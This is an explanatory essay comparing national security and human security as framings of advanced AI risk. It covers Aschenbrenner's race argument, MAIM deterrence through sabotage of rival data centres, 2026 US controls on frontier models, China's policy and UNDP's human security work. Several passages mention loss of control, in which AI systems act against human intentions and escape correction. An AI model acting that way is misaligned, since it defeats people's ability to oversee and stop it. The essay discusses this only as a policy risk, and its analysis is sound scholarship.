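# Human security and national security as framings of advanced AI risk

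## What national security, human security and securitization mean

People have different fears about advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. Some fear cyberattacks or new weapons, some fear losing their work, and some fear a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Governments mostly discuss these dangers as a matter of national security, where the aim of policy is to protect the state and its power relative to rivals. Another tradition, human security, took shape at the United Nations in the 1990s. Its advocates put first the survival, livelihood and dignity of individual people, wherever they live, and regard a person's own government as a possible source of danger as well as a protector.

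The same danger can be described as a threat to the state or as a threat to people. If an AI system discovers a flaw in the control software that dozens of countries use for their electricity grids, a defence ministry will see a threat to the state. Its officials will ask whether a rival has found the flaw too, whether a blackout could hold up the army in a crisis, and whether their own cyber command could use the flaw against the rival's grid. These concerns give them a good reason to keep it secret. Described as a threat to people, the same flaw endangers patients on home ventilators and families whose water pumps run on mains power, on both sides of the border. The obvious remedy is then to tell the software's maker and every grid operator so that they can repair it, and a government that keeps the flaw secret to use as a weapon adds to the danger.

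The two descriptions differ in their framing. A framing is a way of describing a problem that settles what to protect, against what, who should do it and by which means. Security scholars call what a policy sets out to protect its referent object. A framing does not dictate the decision. The defence ministry may well publish the flaw because its own country's grid depends on the same software, but it would do so to protect the state, and the benefit to the patient across the border would be incidental.

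### National security

*What is human security* defines the traditional goal of national security as the defence of the state from external threats. The state in this sense is more than its government. *Human Security Now* (2003), the report of the Commission on Human Security, an international panel that Japan initiated, lists boundaries, people, institutions and values among the things that state security protects. National security therefore protects individuals by protecting the state, because a country that loses a war, or that a rival can blackmail, will struggle to keep its courts and hospitals running.

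Amartya Sen, the economist who co-chaired the Commission, wrote in its report that state security has only an indirect connection with the security of the people who live in the state. Protecting the state protects nearly everyone in it when the government is decent and the threat comes from abroad, but a stronger state can make people less safe if the government itself tortures or starves them.

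The usual tools of national security are deterrence, secrecy, export controls and alliances. Deterrence means threatening an opponent with consequences so severe that it does not attack. Secrecy hides a country's capabilities and weaknesses from its rivals, but also from its own public. Export controls require firms to get a licence before selling sensitive goods or knowledge abroad. Allies pool their strength and promise to help one another if attacked. Most of these tools are meant for use against an opponent, and deterrence works only if that opponent can weigh consequences, so it does not work against an epidemic or an unintended software failure.

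### Human security from 1994 to 2012

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) published the first full statement of human security in its 1994 *Human Development Report*. It argued that security had come to mean the defence of territory, the pursuit of national interests abroad or the avoidance of nuclear war, while the daily worries of ordinary people were neglected. UNDP said human security had two aspects, safety from chronic threats such as hunger, disease and repression, and protection from sudden and hurtful disruptions of daily life at home, at work or in the community. It also revived two phrases that the American secretary of state had used in 1945 when reporting on the conference that founded the United Nations. He had described two fronts in the battle for peace, "freedom from fear" on the security front and "freedom from want" on the economic and social front.

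UNDP then sorted the threats under seven headings: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political security. In *Human Security*, the political scientist Roland Paris (2001) made an early objection to the breadth of these headings. He noted that personal security alone covers threats ranging from torture and war to domestic violence, drug use and traffic accidents. Most later definitions are in some way a response to his objection.

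The Commission on Human Security, which Sen chaired with Sadako Ogata, the former UN High Commissioner for Refugees, defined human security as protecting "the vital core of all human lives", a set of elementary rights and freedoms, against threats that are both severe and widespread. It declined to list what belongs to the core because people in different societies consider different things vital. It did name two methods, protection and empowerment, and held that nearly every situation calls for both. States, international agencies, private organisations and firms provide protection by shielding people from dangers they cannot avert alone. Empowerment enables people to act on their own behalf, and it has no real counterpart among the tools of national security. In the case of the grid, backup generators at the hospital are protection, while giving residents the information and legal standing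 to challenge a negligent power company is empowerment.

Sen also explained what human security adds to human development, which UNDP already promoted. Development concerns expansion, or growth with equity, while human security concerns what happens to people when things go wrong, or "downturns with security". He observed that people who gain together during growth may still suffer unequally in a downturn, as in the Asian financial crisis of 1997–99, which threw many people into hardship in countries with a long record of widely shared growth.

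Neither UNDP nor the Commission wanted to abolish state security. The Commission called the state the fundamental purveyor of security, but said it often fails in this duty and at times threatens its own people. Governments were more comfortable with the state's role as protector than with the criticism. In September 2012, UN News (2012) reported, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on human security by consensus. Jordan's representative, who introduced it, stressed that it kept human security separate from the responsibility to protect, the principle under which other states may step in when a government fails to protect its population from genocide and similar crimes. Resolution 66/290 describes human security as "an approach to assist Member States" with challenges to the survival, livelihood and dignity of their people. It leaves governments the primary role and excludes the use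 of force.

That idea is much tamer than the one the Commission had put forward. *Human security defining the elephant and imagining its tasks* says that powerful practitioners of traditional diplomacy can either resist such a phrase outright or interpret it until it fits the existing order. The resolution seems to take the second course. No state disputed the standing it gives human security, but it offers very little that people threatened by their own government can appeal to.

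### A narrow and a broad version

Supporters of human security have never agreed on how much it covers. The narrow version, associated with Canada and Norway, concentrates on freedom from fear, meaning freedom from violence. Its best-known product is the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. The broad version, associated with Japan, gives equal weight to freedom from want. The Japanese foreign ministry's definition, as Paris quotes it, covers environmental degradation, organised crime, drugs, refugee movements, poverty and infectious diseases such as AIDS. The documents divide less neatly than the textbooks suggest, since Canada's own definition, Paris pointed out, also included an acceptable quality of life, good governance, social justice and sustainable development.

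The case for the broad version rests largely on death counts. According to the Commission on Human Security, lethal violence killed more than 800,000 people a year at the start of the century, while accident and illness caused more than 22 million preventable deaths in 2001. A concept meant to protect individual lives therefore leaves out most of these deaths if it covers only violence. Supporters of the narrow version reply that a policy needs a manageable object. *What is human security* concedes that the broad conception may help campaigners, but finds it of limited use for policy analysis and notes that researchers have rarely built a programme on it. The choice matters a good deal for AI because both versions cover an autonomous weapon that kills civilians, but only the broad one covers a family that loses its income to automation.

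### Counting secure years

One way to resolve the dispute is to make human security measurable. In *Rethinking Human Security*, King and Murray (2002) proposed defining it as the number of future years a person can expect to live outside "generalized poverty". A person is in generalized poverty when they fall below a minimum threshold in any one important area of life. King and Murray suggested five areas (income, health, education, political freedom and democracy) and, for most of them, deliberately low thresholds: an income of $365 a year in 1985 prices, adjusted for purchasing power; a health score of 0.25 on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health; five or six years of schooling; and a vote in at least one free and fair election. Because falling below any one threshold is enough, the measure doesn't require deciding how much schooling would make up for a given amount of illness.

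If S(t) is the chance that a person is still alive in year t, and P(t) the chance that she is then in generalized poverty, her secure years are the sum of S(t) × [1 − P(t)] over all future years. (The full formula also allows for discounting the distant future.) Here is the sum, in blocks of ten years and with invented numbers, for a data-entry clerk in a poor country:

| Years from now | Chance of being alive | Chance of generalized poverty, if alive | Secure years |
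|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10 × 1.0 × 0.9 = 9.0 |
| 10–20 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 7.2 |
| 20–30 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 10 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 5.6 |
| 30–40 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.0 |

She can expect 30 more years of life, of which 23.8 are secure. If software takes over her work and her chance of generalized poverty in the first decade rises from 0.1 to 0.4, that decade yields 6.0 secure years instead of 9.0, a loss of 3.0. A one-in-ten risk of being killed tomorrow would reduce her 23.8 secure years by a tenth, or about 2.4. The measure therefore makes it possible to rank a threat to livelihood against a threat to life, which the list of seven headings does not.

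However, it ranks them by a severe rule that counts a year below any threshold as nothing, as if the person were dead. Many poor people would reject that valuation of their lives. King and Murray mention car workers in Detroit who feel insecure because they might lose their jobs. These workers would probably stay far above the low threshold of $365 a year, so their fear hardly counts. Much of what people in rich countries dread from automation would also go uncounted.

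### Is the concept too vague?

Paris thought the problem went deeper than measurement. He wrote that human security is "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness" and gives little guidance to officials who must choose among competing goals, partly because the definitions exclude almost nothing and partly because supporters decline to rank what they include. One pair of scholars listed ten components and then insisted that these formed no hierarchy. Paris argued that the concept is no more useful to researchers, because if poverty is by definition a form of insecurity, nobody can sensibly investigate whether poverty causes insecurity.

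Paris also explained why the term "human security" was vague. Middle powers, development agencies and campaign groups could all support it because it was loose, and a sharper definition would have driven some of them away. He did not object to this as politics. He credited the coalition with the landmine treaty and with progress towards an international criminal court, and observed that a slogan can work without a clear meaning. He objected only to treating the slogan as a framework for analysis.

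The narrow version answers much of this criticism. If human security means freedom from violence, researchers can test whether poverty causes insecurity. Others prefer a hybrid definition with a threshold, which includes any type of threat above a certain severity. Owen (2004), in *Human Security*, proposed one, drawing on 21 commentaries by scholars in the field, and *Challenges and opportunities for defining and measuring human security* recommends the same approach. The Commission's phrase about severe and widespread threats already suggests such a threshold.

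A threshold determines which threats count but does not rank them, and someone still has to decide where to set it. Paris raised this problem with an early draft by King and Murray, who chose their areas by asking what people would fight over or risk their lives and property for. He objected that they had not shown that the five areas had much to do with actual violent conflict, and that residents of certain Belfast neighbourhoods could score high on the draft index while facing a serious risk of being murdered. The published formula largely fixes the Belfast problem, since a risk of murder lowers the chance of being alive, but the choice of areas remains a value judgement.

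National security is also an imprecise concept. The political scientist Arnold Wolfers called it an "ambiguous symbol" in 1952. But it has ministries, budgets and commanders to settle priorities every year, whether or not the concept is clear, and human security mostly lacks these. Vagueness is therefore a more serious problem for a concept that no institution supports.

Paris suggested keeping the term "human security" as a label for a field of research. He sorted security studies by whose security is at stake and whether the threats are only military or also of other kinds. Separating these questions helps avoid the common mistake of treating a wider range of threats as a shift away from the state. If a government adds cyberattacks, chip supplies and unemployment to its list of threats because they weaken the country, the referent object is still the state. Paris called research on such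 threats to the state "redefined security" and reserved "human security" for research on threats to societies, groups and individuals.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

While national security and human security concern what security ought to protect, the theory of securitization explains how an issue comes to count as a security matter at all. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose group became known as the Copenhagen School, set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argue that an issue becomes a security issue when someone persuades others to treat it as one, and that the size of the danger does not decide this. Road accidents, for example, kill a great many people every year without any government declaring an emergency.

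Securitization begins when a securitizing actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister or a general, names a referent object and declares that a threat to its survival leaves no time for ordinary procedure. The theory calls this attempt a securitizing move. An audience must then accept the claim. The audience may be a parliament, the public, allied governments or sometimes a small circle of officials. If it accepts, the actor can take exceptional measures that the audience would otherwise have refused. For example, a minister might tell parliament that a rival's lead in AI endangers the nation's existence, and ask for powers to take over private data centres and classify their research. Securitization succeeds if parliament agrees and fails if members reply that competition law and the normal budget are enough, even if the rival's lead is real.

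Securitization theory therefore does not address whether a threat is genuine. Wæver favored desecuritization, which means returning an issue to ordinary political bargaining, because emergency politics cuts debate short and strengthens whoever holds emergency powers. Critics have argued that it is often unclear which audience's consent counted and when that audience gave it.

Human security fits awkwardly into this scheme. Paris described its supporters' strategy as an attempt to appropriate the term "security", which conveys urgency and commands public attention and money. Yet they mostly ask for clinics, treaties and legal rights, all of which belong to normal politics. They risk convincing their audience of the threat but losing control of the measures that follow. Once people accept that AI threatens their survival, the body best placed to take exceptional action is usually the state,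 which on the human security view may itself endanger them.

### Individuals and the species

The referent object can also be larger than a state. Scholars speak of macrosecuritization when an actor invokes something like the whole of humanity, and the political scientist Nathan Sears called policy aimed at humanity's survival "existential security". The security of humanity sounds almost the same as human security, and even specialists conflate them. Frene Ginwala, a South African member of the Commission on Human Security, wrote in its report that the focus should move from states to people's interests "or the interests of humanity, as a collective", as if the two were interchangeable.

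The founders of human security mostly had individuals in mind, rather than humanity as a whole. UNDP argued in 1994 that most people feel insecure because of daily worries rather than the dread of a worldwide cataclysm, and it called the prospect of collective suicide by nuclear weapons "always exaggerated". King and Murray deliberately leave future generations out of their measure. Under that measure, a one per cent chance that everyone on earth dies tomorrow reduces the secure years of the clerk in the example by 0.24. An independent one per cent chance of death for each person reduces hers by the same amount, and the population average is also the same in both cases. Someone concerned with humanity will see an enormous difference, because in the second case about ninety-nine people in a hundred live on and have descendants.

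Efforts to protect human survival can also conflict with people's freedoms. Constant surveillance of everyone with access to powerful computers might lower the chance that somebody builds a system capable of ending human life, but it would take away some of the elementary freedoms that the Commission placed in the vital core.

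## The case for treating advanced AI as a national security matter

The case for treating advanced AI as a national security matter starts from a forecast that the country leading in AI could defeat any other militarily. Falling behind would then put the state itself at risk. The best-known version of this argument is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

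### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. Companies could then run hundreds of millions of copies, which might make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year and produce superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The rest of his argument depends on this speed, and he grants that ordinary regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly.

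He then argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, citing the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in sensors, guided munitions and aircraft. If superintelligent researchers made a century's worth of military advances in under a decade, a lead of one to three years could give a similar advantage. He thinks even nuclear weapons would not protect the weaker side, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its launchers.

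The comparison with the Gulf War is weak in two ways. The coalition won with equipment it had already built, tested and trained with, whereas a lead in AI is at first only a lead in research. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear power needs only a few surviving warheads to make attacking it extremely risky. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would shorten the time between inventing weapons and producing them, and that superhuman hacking might disable an army without any new hardware. He admits that unknown obstacles could slow all this down.

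The case also rests on the risk of theft. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. When Aschenbrenner wrote, Google DeepMind placed itself at level 0 on a security scale where level 4 was the minimum for resisting the most capable states. He worries just as much about algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training better models, which he thinks could be worth a ten- to hundredfold increase in computing power. A rival could steal both and wipe out a lead that had cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

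Aschenbrenner concludes that only a state can protect the weights of advanced AI models from theft. A security expert told him that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably steal the weights if it made the theft its first priority, and that only something close to a government project could reduce the odds to single digits. Governments can vet staff intensively, imprison people who leak secrets and guard data centres like military bases. Aschenbrenner also argues on constitutional grounds that superintelligence would be a weapon, and that democracies, which have long insisted that elected governments command the military, should not make an exception for the chief executive of a start-up.

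Finally, a lead gives a country time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner thinks that controlling AI systems much smarter than people is an unsolved problem, and that developers may need to stop for perhaps six months at a critical moment to work on it. A country two years ahead could do so and still be eighteen months ahead, but one only two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it would probably not stop. On this view, measures that protect the state from its rival also protect everyone from a loss of control over AI.

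Aschenbrenner considers it fanciful to hope that a treaty could secure the same pause without a race, because the gains from cheating would be too great. Arms control in the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, countries would find it hard to resist a secret crash programme. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to get clearly ahead first, then offer China and others non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if they give up their own superintelligence projects. The lead would come from what he calls "The Project", a merged national effort under government direction that he expected by 2027 or 2028.

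Aschenbrenner's argument is what securitization theory calls a securitizing move, as the critic Gideon Futerman has also argued. It treats the free world as the referent object, the thing to be protected, and dismisses regulation as too slow. Lawfare pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund built on the same thesis, which is a reason to check his premises but doesn't refute them. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviews Aschenbrenner's record so far and judges his forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to tighten security as the stakes rose, but Dubach points instead to commercial deals and looser export controls.

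In my reading, the last step would be the weakest if it stood alone. A lead gives a government room for caution, but the argument does not establish that the government would use it.

Officials who believe that a few months will decide the outcome will always have a reason to keep going. Aschenbrenner himself says he is not confident that a government project would be competent.

### Deterrence instead of victory

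Aschenbrenner concedes in a footnote that a country about to lose the race would have a strong incentive to disable its rival's data centres while it still could. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) centres its argument on that incentive. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They worry about a rival that turns an AI lead into dominance, terrorists who use AI to hack or to design viruses, and a loss of control over AI.

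In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject three common strategies. They argue that a hands-off policy would let dangerous capabilities spread to anyone, and that a moratorium would fail without a way to verify and enforce it. A national project to monopolise superintelligence, roughly what Aschenbrenner proposes, would look to China like preparation for conquest. China would then have strong reason to sabotage the project, and nobody can hide a data centre of that size from satellites.

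*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival making a bid for superintelligence can spy on the project, then escalate to covert sabotage, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bombing the data centres or their power supply. If each side knows that the other can and will do this, neither gains by making the bid. The threat is stronger because states also fear that a rival could lose control of its system and endanger them too.

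Both strategies aim to protect the state, but they recommend treating the rival in nearly opposite ways. Aschenbrenner wants to win and then negotiate, while Hendrycks and colleagues want to make winning impossible. Aschenbrenner would also seal off the laboratories, whereas MAIM works only if each side can see roughly what the other is doing. Both strategies would keep weights away from terrorists and control exports of advanced chips. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) does not count MAIM as racing, because mutual deterrence slows both sides down.

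The same paper identifies a serious weakness in deterrence. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and a crisis could escalate quickly. The hardened sites that Aschenbrenner recommends would therefore undermine deterrence. There is also no clear line to cross, because a training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like one that produces a better office assistant, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to such criticisms that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone endorses the doctrine, so it is better to add stabilising measures in advance. This is a good argument for preparing, but it does not show that the resulting balance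 would hold.

### The argument from capacity

Another argument for the national security framing, which doesn't depend on superintelligence, is that any serious control of AI requires someone to detect secret projects, inspect data centres, stop chip smuggling and punish violations. This is true even when the aim is to protect humanity or individual people. Intelligence services, customs officers and prosecutors do such work, and states employ nearly all of them.

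States can also find money quickly once they believe in a threat. Aschenbrenner recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to receive only $6,000 at first for his work on nuclear fission, but that the American government launched a full-scale bomb programme in December 1941. In spring 2020, Congress appropriated more than a tenth of national income within weeks of Covid-19's arrival. Aschenbrenner also credits American military power with upholding the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons.

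Supporters also argue that a national security framing may motivate people who care little about appeals to humanity. A finance minister who is reluctant to spend money on foreigners and future generations may well act if a security official warns that the country's own power stations are at risk.

The argument establishes that states must take part, but not that the state must be the referent object (the thing to be protected), because a government can send the same inspectors into the same data centre to protect individual people. Supporters can answer that agencies follow their mandates, and that the agencies with the most relevant skills have a mandate to protect the state. The United States provided some evidence in June 2026 of how these agencies use those skills.

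### The American order and the withdrawal of two models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its purpose clause credits American leadership in AI to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", yet the order set up government testing of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. The order supports the point about motive, since an administration hostile to regulation accepted oversight once the subject was national security.

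The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. These agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026). They then had to design a voluntary framework that would give the government access to such models up to 30 days before release. The order also creates a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share information about software flaws and repair them. The order adopts this remedy to protect American systems, but in the earlier example of the electricity grid, repairing the flaws also protects the patients.

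The framework had to be voluntary because, according to Just Security, the president could lawfully have imposed licensing only under an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government turned to export controls. The Commerce Department barred the AI company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the ban also applied within the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that it covered even Anthropic's non-citizen employees, and the company disabled both models for everyone.

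The government did not publish the directive. Anthropic thought it might rest on a "misunderstanding" about security flaws in Fable 5, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process set out in statute. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could defeat their national security purpose by slowing American innovation and helping Chinese competitors.

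On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes a post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary in name only. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

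The episode supports the argument from capacity, because a single letter took two of the world's most capable models off the market within hours. It also shows that export controls are poorly suited to the danger, because they sort users by nationality. If a flaw in Fable 5 made it useful to criminals, an American criminal was as dangerous as a foreign one, while a foreign hospital repairing its software posed no danger. Because the government published neither the directive nor a standard, outsiders could not tell whether the decision was about safety or politics. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested it was political, citing the administration's long feud with Anthropic over safeguards on military use.

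### China's official approach

Chinese official documents also treat AI as a matter of state security, though they define security more broadly. The National Security Law of 2015 makes the security of the people the purpose of national security work and political security its foundation. Political security means above all the rule of the Communist Party and the socialist system. The law differs from human security, despite the similar wording, because it gives individuals no claim against their own state.

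China's 2017 AI development plan, issued by the State Council, described AI as a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition. The country's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, address domestic dangers. They forbid content that incites the subversion of state power or undermines national unity, and they require a security assessment for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise society. They also protect individuals by prohibiting discrimination and safeguarding privacy.

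This approach also covers loss of control. A national standards committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 that lists AI escaping human control among future risks, and a second version in September 2025 gave this risk more attention. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which makes it easy to group a chatbot's political errors with loss of control. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article that provides for AI research support, risk monitoring and security supervision.

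These documents support the national security case in one respect, because they show that a foreign government seeking China's cooperation will be dealing with officials who already think in terms of state security and list loss of control among their concerns. The documents offer less support for Aschenbrenner's picture of a sprint towards superintelligence, since much of their detail concerns domestic order and the spread of useful applications.

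### Does the race make the state less safe?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute challenge the case on national security grounds. They argue that arms-race reasoning lowers the safety standards for military AI and so weakens the country it is supposed to protect.

Khlaaf and West begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr held that engineers can estimate how likely a system is to kill people, but that society must decide how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people exposed. Engineers can then test a system against a fixed number. The strictest of the standard safety levels that Khlaaf and West cite allows a protective system to fail at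 most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and the loosest allows up to one failure in ten.

No public body has set such limits for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers have instead adopted looser methods and given them the names of established ones. In safety engineering, a "safety case" is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for one specific use. Developers now apply the term to claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or defining the use. Khlaaf and West compare this with aviation, where regulators certify each aircraft design against specific requirements and no test exists for vehicles in general.

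Khlaaf and West's main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Defense Department created to work out how to evaluate general-purpose AI models for military use. It tested broad capabilities instead of applying established safety methods, and the department followed it with a unit for rapid experimentation. Khlaaf and West make a similar complaint about Britain's AI Security Institute, which had recently dropped the word "Safety" from its name. The US Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models have inherent security vulnerabilities and did not recommend them for operations. An adversary could make a military model select the wrong targets by tampering with data or components it shares with its commercial version. A country that rushed such systems into service to stay ahead of China would give China a new way to attack it.

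Khlaaf and West's argument is strongest for systems that armed forces are adopting now. It is weaker where they treat dangerous AI capabilities as speculation. Since they wrote, models have become good enough at finding software flaws that governments must plan for it. Khlaaf and West also group together people who want rapid military adoption and people who fear a loss of control. Aschenbrenner, for example, would rather keep superintelligence in isolated research facilities and field only the narrower weapons it invents, although he expects events to force faster deployment.

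The best reply accepts that rivalry corrupts judgement about risk. Hendrycks and colleagues agree, and recall that Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project leader, would tolerate at most a three-in-a-million chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They propose using deterrence to remove the reward for racing. A defender can add that the history in Khlaaf and West's paper counts against blaming the national security framing itself. Starr developed his methods during a nuclear arms race, and the Defense Department has its own long-standing safety standard. A state needs reliable weapons, so even an official who cares only about the state has good reason to insist on strict tests.

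That reply shows that high standards are compatible with the national security framing, but it doesn't show that governments will maintain those standards under pressure. Starr's method also requires the public to help decide how much risk is acceptable. The American process of June 2026 measures AI models against classified benchmarks, so the public cannot judge how much risk the government has chosen to accept.

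## The case for treating advanced AI as a human security matter

The case for human security starts with the people left out of national decisions about AI, both citizens who cannot see what their officials have decided and foreigners who have no officials involved. Its advocates would judge AI policy by what happens to these people.

UNDP has made most of this case. Its 2022 special report, *New threats to human security in the Anthropocene*, has a chapter on digital technology. UNDP later held a one-day colloquium at UN headquarters, "Human Security at 30: New Horizons in the AI Age", for more than 300 policymakers, researchers and civic leaders (described in *HDRO colloquium explores “Human Security and AI for Human Development”*). The discussions informed UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025*, which argues that attention to AI's feats obscures "what really matters: people's choices".

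Much of UNDP's evidence concerns facial recognition and scoring software, which is far less capable than today's leading models. But the arguments are about who controls a technology and who is harmed when it goes wrong, and most of them apply to more capable systems too.

### Risk without a say

At the colloquium, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord said that the countries that develop a powerful technology will probably get a larger share of its benefits than others, but that if the technology threatens human existence, everyone on earth bears that danger equally.

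Suppose a country has 4 per cent of the world's population and would receive half the benefits of a new AI system, which also has some chance of killing everyone. A government that counts only its own citizens weighs half the benefits against 4 per cent of the deaths, so it will accept a risk 12.5 times as high (0.5 ÷ 0.04) as someone who counts everybody equally. If a country of the same size had no AI laboratory and received 1 per cent of the benefits, a government that counted only its own citizens would accept just a quarter of the risk that the impartial judge accepts (0.01 ÷ 0.04). But only the first government decides whether to take the risk. Aschenbrenner's offer to share the peaceful benefits would narrow the gap between the two countries, but the first government would still make the decision.

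Dangers short of extinction are less evenly spread and often hit poor countries hardest. According to UNDP, sub-Saharan Africa had 799 secure servers per million people in 2020, against a world average of 11,516. The median time to detect a cyberattack was 17 days in the Americas and 76 in the Asia-Pacific region. Developing countries also have little influence over security standards, because firms elsewhere design most digital products. A hospital in Zambia, for example, had no part in the American decisions of June 2026 about who could use two of the world's most capable models. But it might need such a model to find security holes in its systems before criminals do.

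People with no say over advanced AI also depend on safety work that others pay for. *'Alarming' slowdown in human development* (Global Issues, 2025) reports that UNDP found too little investment in AI safety even in East Asia, a centre of AI research.

Ord's point is hard to answer as a complaint about fairness, but a wider vote would not necessarily produce more caution. Many people want the technology soon. IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development* says that two-thirds of respondents to UNDP's survey for the 2025 report hoped to use AI in education, health or work within a year. Governments without AI laboratories might well vote to speed up development.

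### When the state is the danger

The national security case depends on trusting a government with the most powerful AI systems, and UNDP gives reasons to doubt that trust. When it wrote, at least 64 governments were using facial recognition and only three countries had banned it. Governments can use the technology to suppress protest or single out ethnic minorities. American software also misidentified women and people of colour far more often than white men, and police have charged Black people with crimes they did not commit after a false match.

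Repression takes a lot of labour, and more capable AI would remove that practical limit. A secret police force that wants to read everyone's messages needs huge numbers of clerks and informers, some of whom will leak, dawdle or refuse. Software can read and cross-reference messages without them. Aschenbrenner wants an elected government to command superintelligence, as it would an army. That offers little protection to people under an unelected government, or to a minority that an elected government dislikes.

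A defender of national security can reply that a weak state leaves its citizens at the mercy of foreign powers that may treat them worse. But protecting citizens from a rival doesn't justify removing their protection from their own officials. UNDP warns that states and companies can invoke "security concerns" to defend their privileges, including under the label of human security.

### Harm without an enemy

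In its account of the colloquium, UNDP characterises human security by its attention to vulnerabilities that do not come from hostile actions. AI already produces many of these. British scientists found that almost all collections of eye-disease images come from patients in China, Europe and North America, so software trained on them is less dependable for everyone else, though nobody intended this. Drivers and couriers who get their work through apps told researchers that they could not refuse a job without hurting their ratings, and they worked an average of 65 hours a week in taxis and 59 in delivery. When a British shopworkers' union surveyed its members, 67 per cent were "not at all confident" that they understood how their employer used data about their performance.

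Deterrence does not help against such harms, or against many of the ways people could lose control of an advanced AI system, because the company responsible may have meant well and been careful.

However, the two framings overlap more than the argument implies. Hendrycks and colleagues list loss of control among the threats to the state, and any government can worry about accidents that weaken the country. A human security approach would add only the harms that do not weaken the state, such as a patient's misdiagnosis or a courier's exhaustion.

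### What affected people know

Agency, a person's ability to act on their own values and goals whether or not they end up better off, is central to UNDP's special report. The 2025 report also examines how AI can enhance or subvert it. The argument is partly moral and partly about information. Warehouse workers know what happens when software sets the pace, which a ministry can't learn by counting their jobs. American safety regulators recorded a disproportionate number of injuries at Amazon warehouses, which UNDP links to pressure from algorithms.

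Official statistics can also miss how insecure people feel. Before Covid-19, average incomes, health and schooling had reached record levels, yet UNDP estimated that six in seven people felt insecure. Even in the most developed countries, fewer than a quarter of people felt secure, and some of the largest increases in insecurity occurred there.

This kind of knowledge is limited to harms people have experienced, and nobody outside a laboratory has encountered an unreleased model. Consulting people can establish how much risk they are willing to accept, which is the judgement Starr wanted society to make about nuclear power, but not how large the risk is.

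### Kaldor on security and legitimacy

Mary Kaldor, a scholar of global governance at the London School of Economics, argues that states themselves should want human security. In *Human Security: Practical Possibilities* (2020), she begins with what she calls old wars, fought between European states in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries by regular armies that sought a decisive battle. To get money and soldiers, rulers bargained with their subjects, granting them civil, then political, and finally economic and social rights. War thus helped to build states and make them legitimate.

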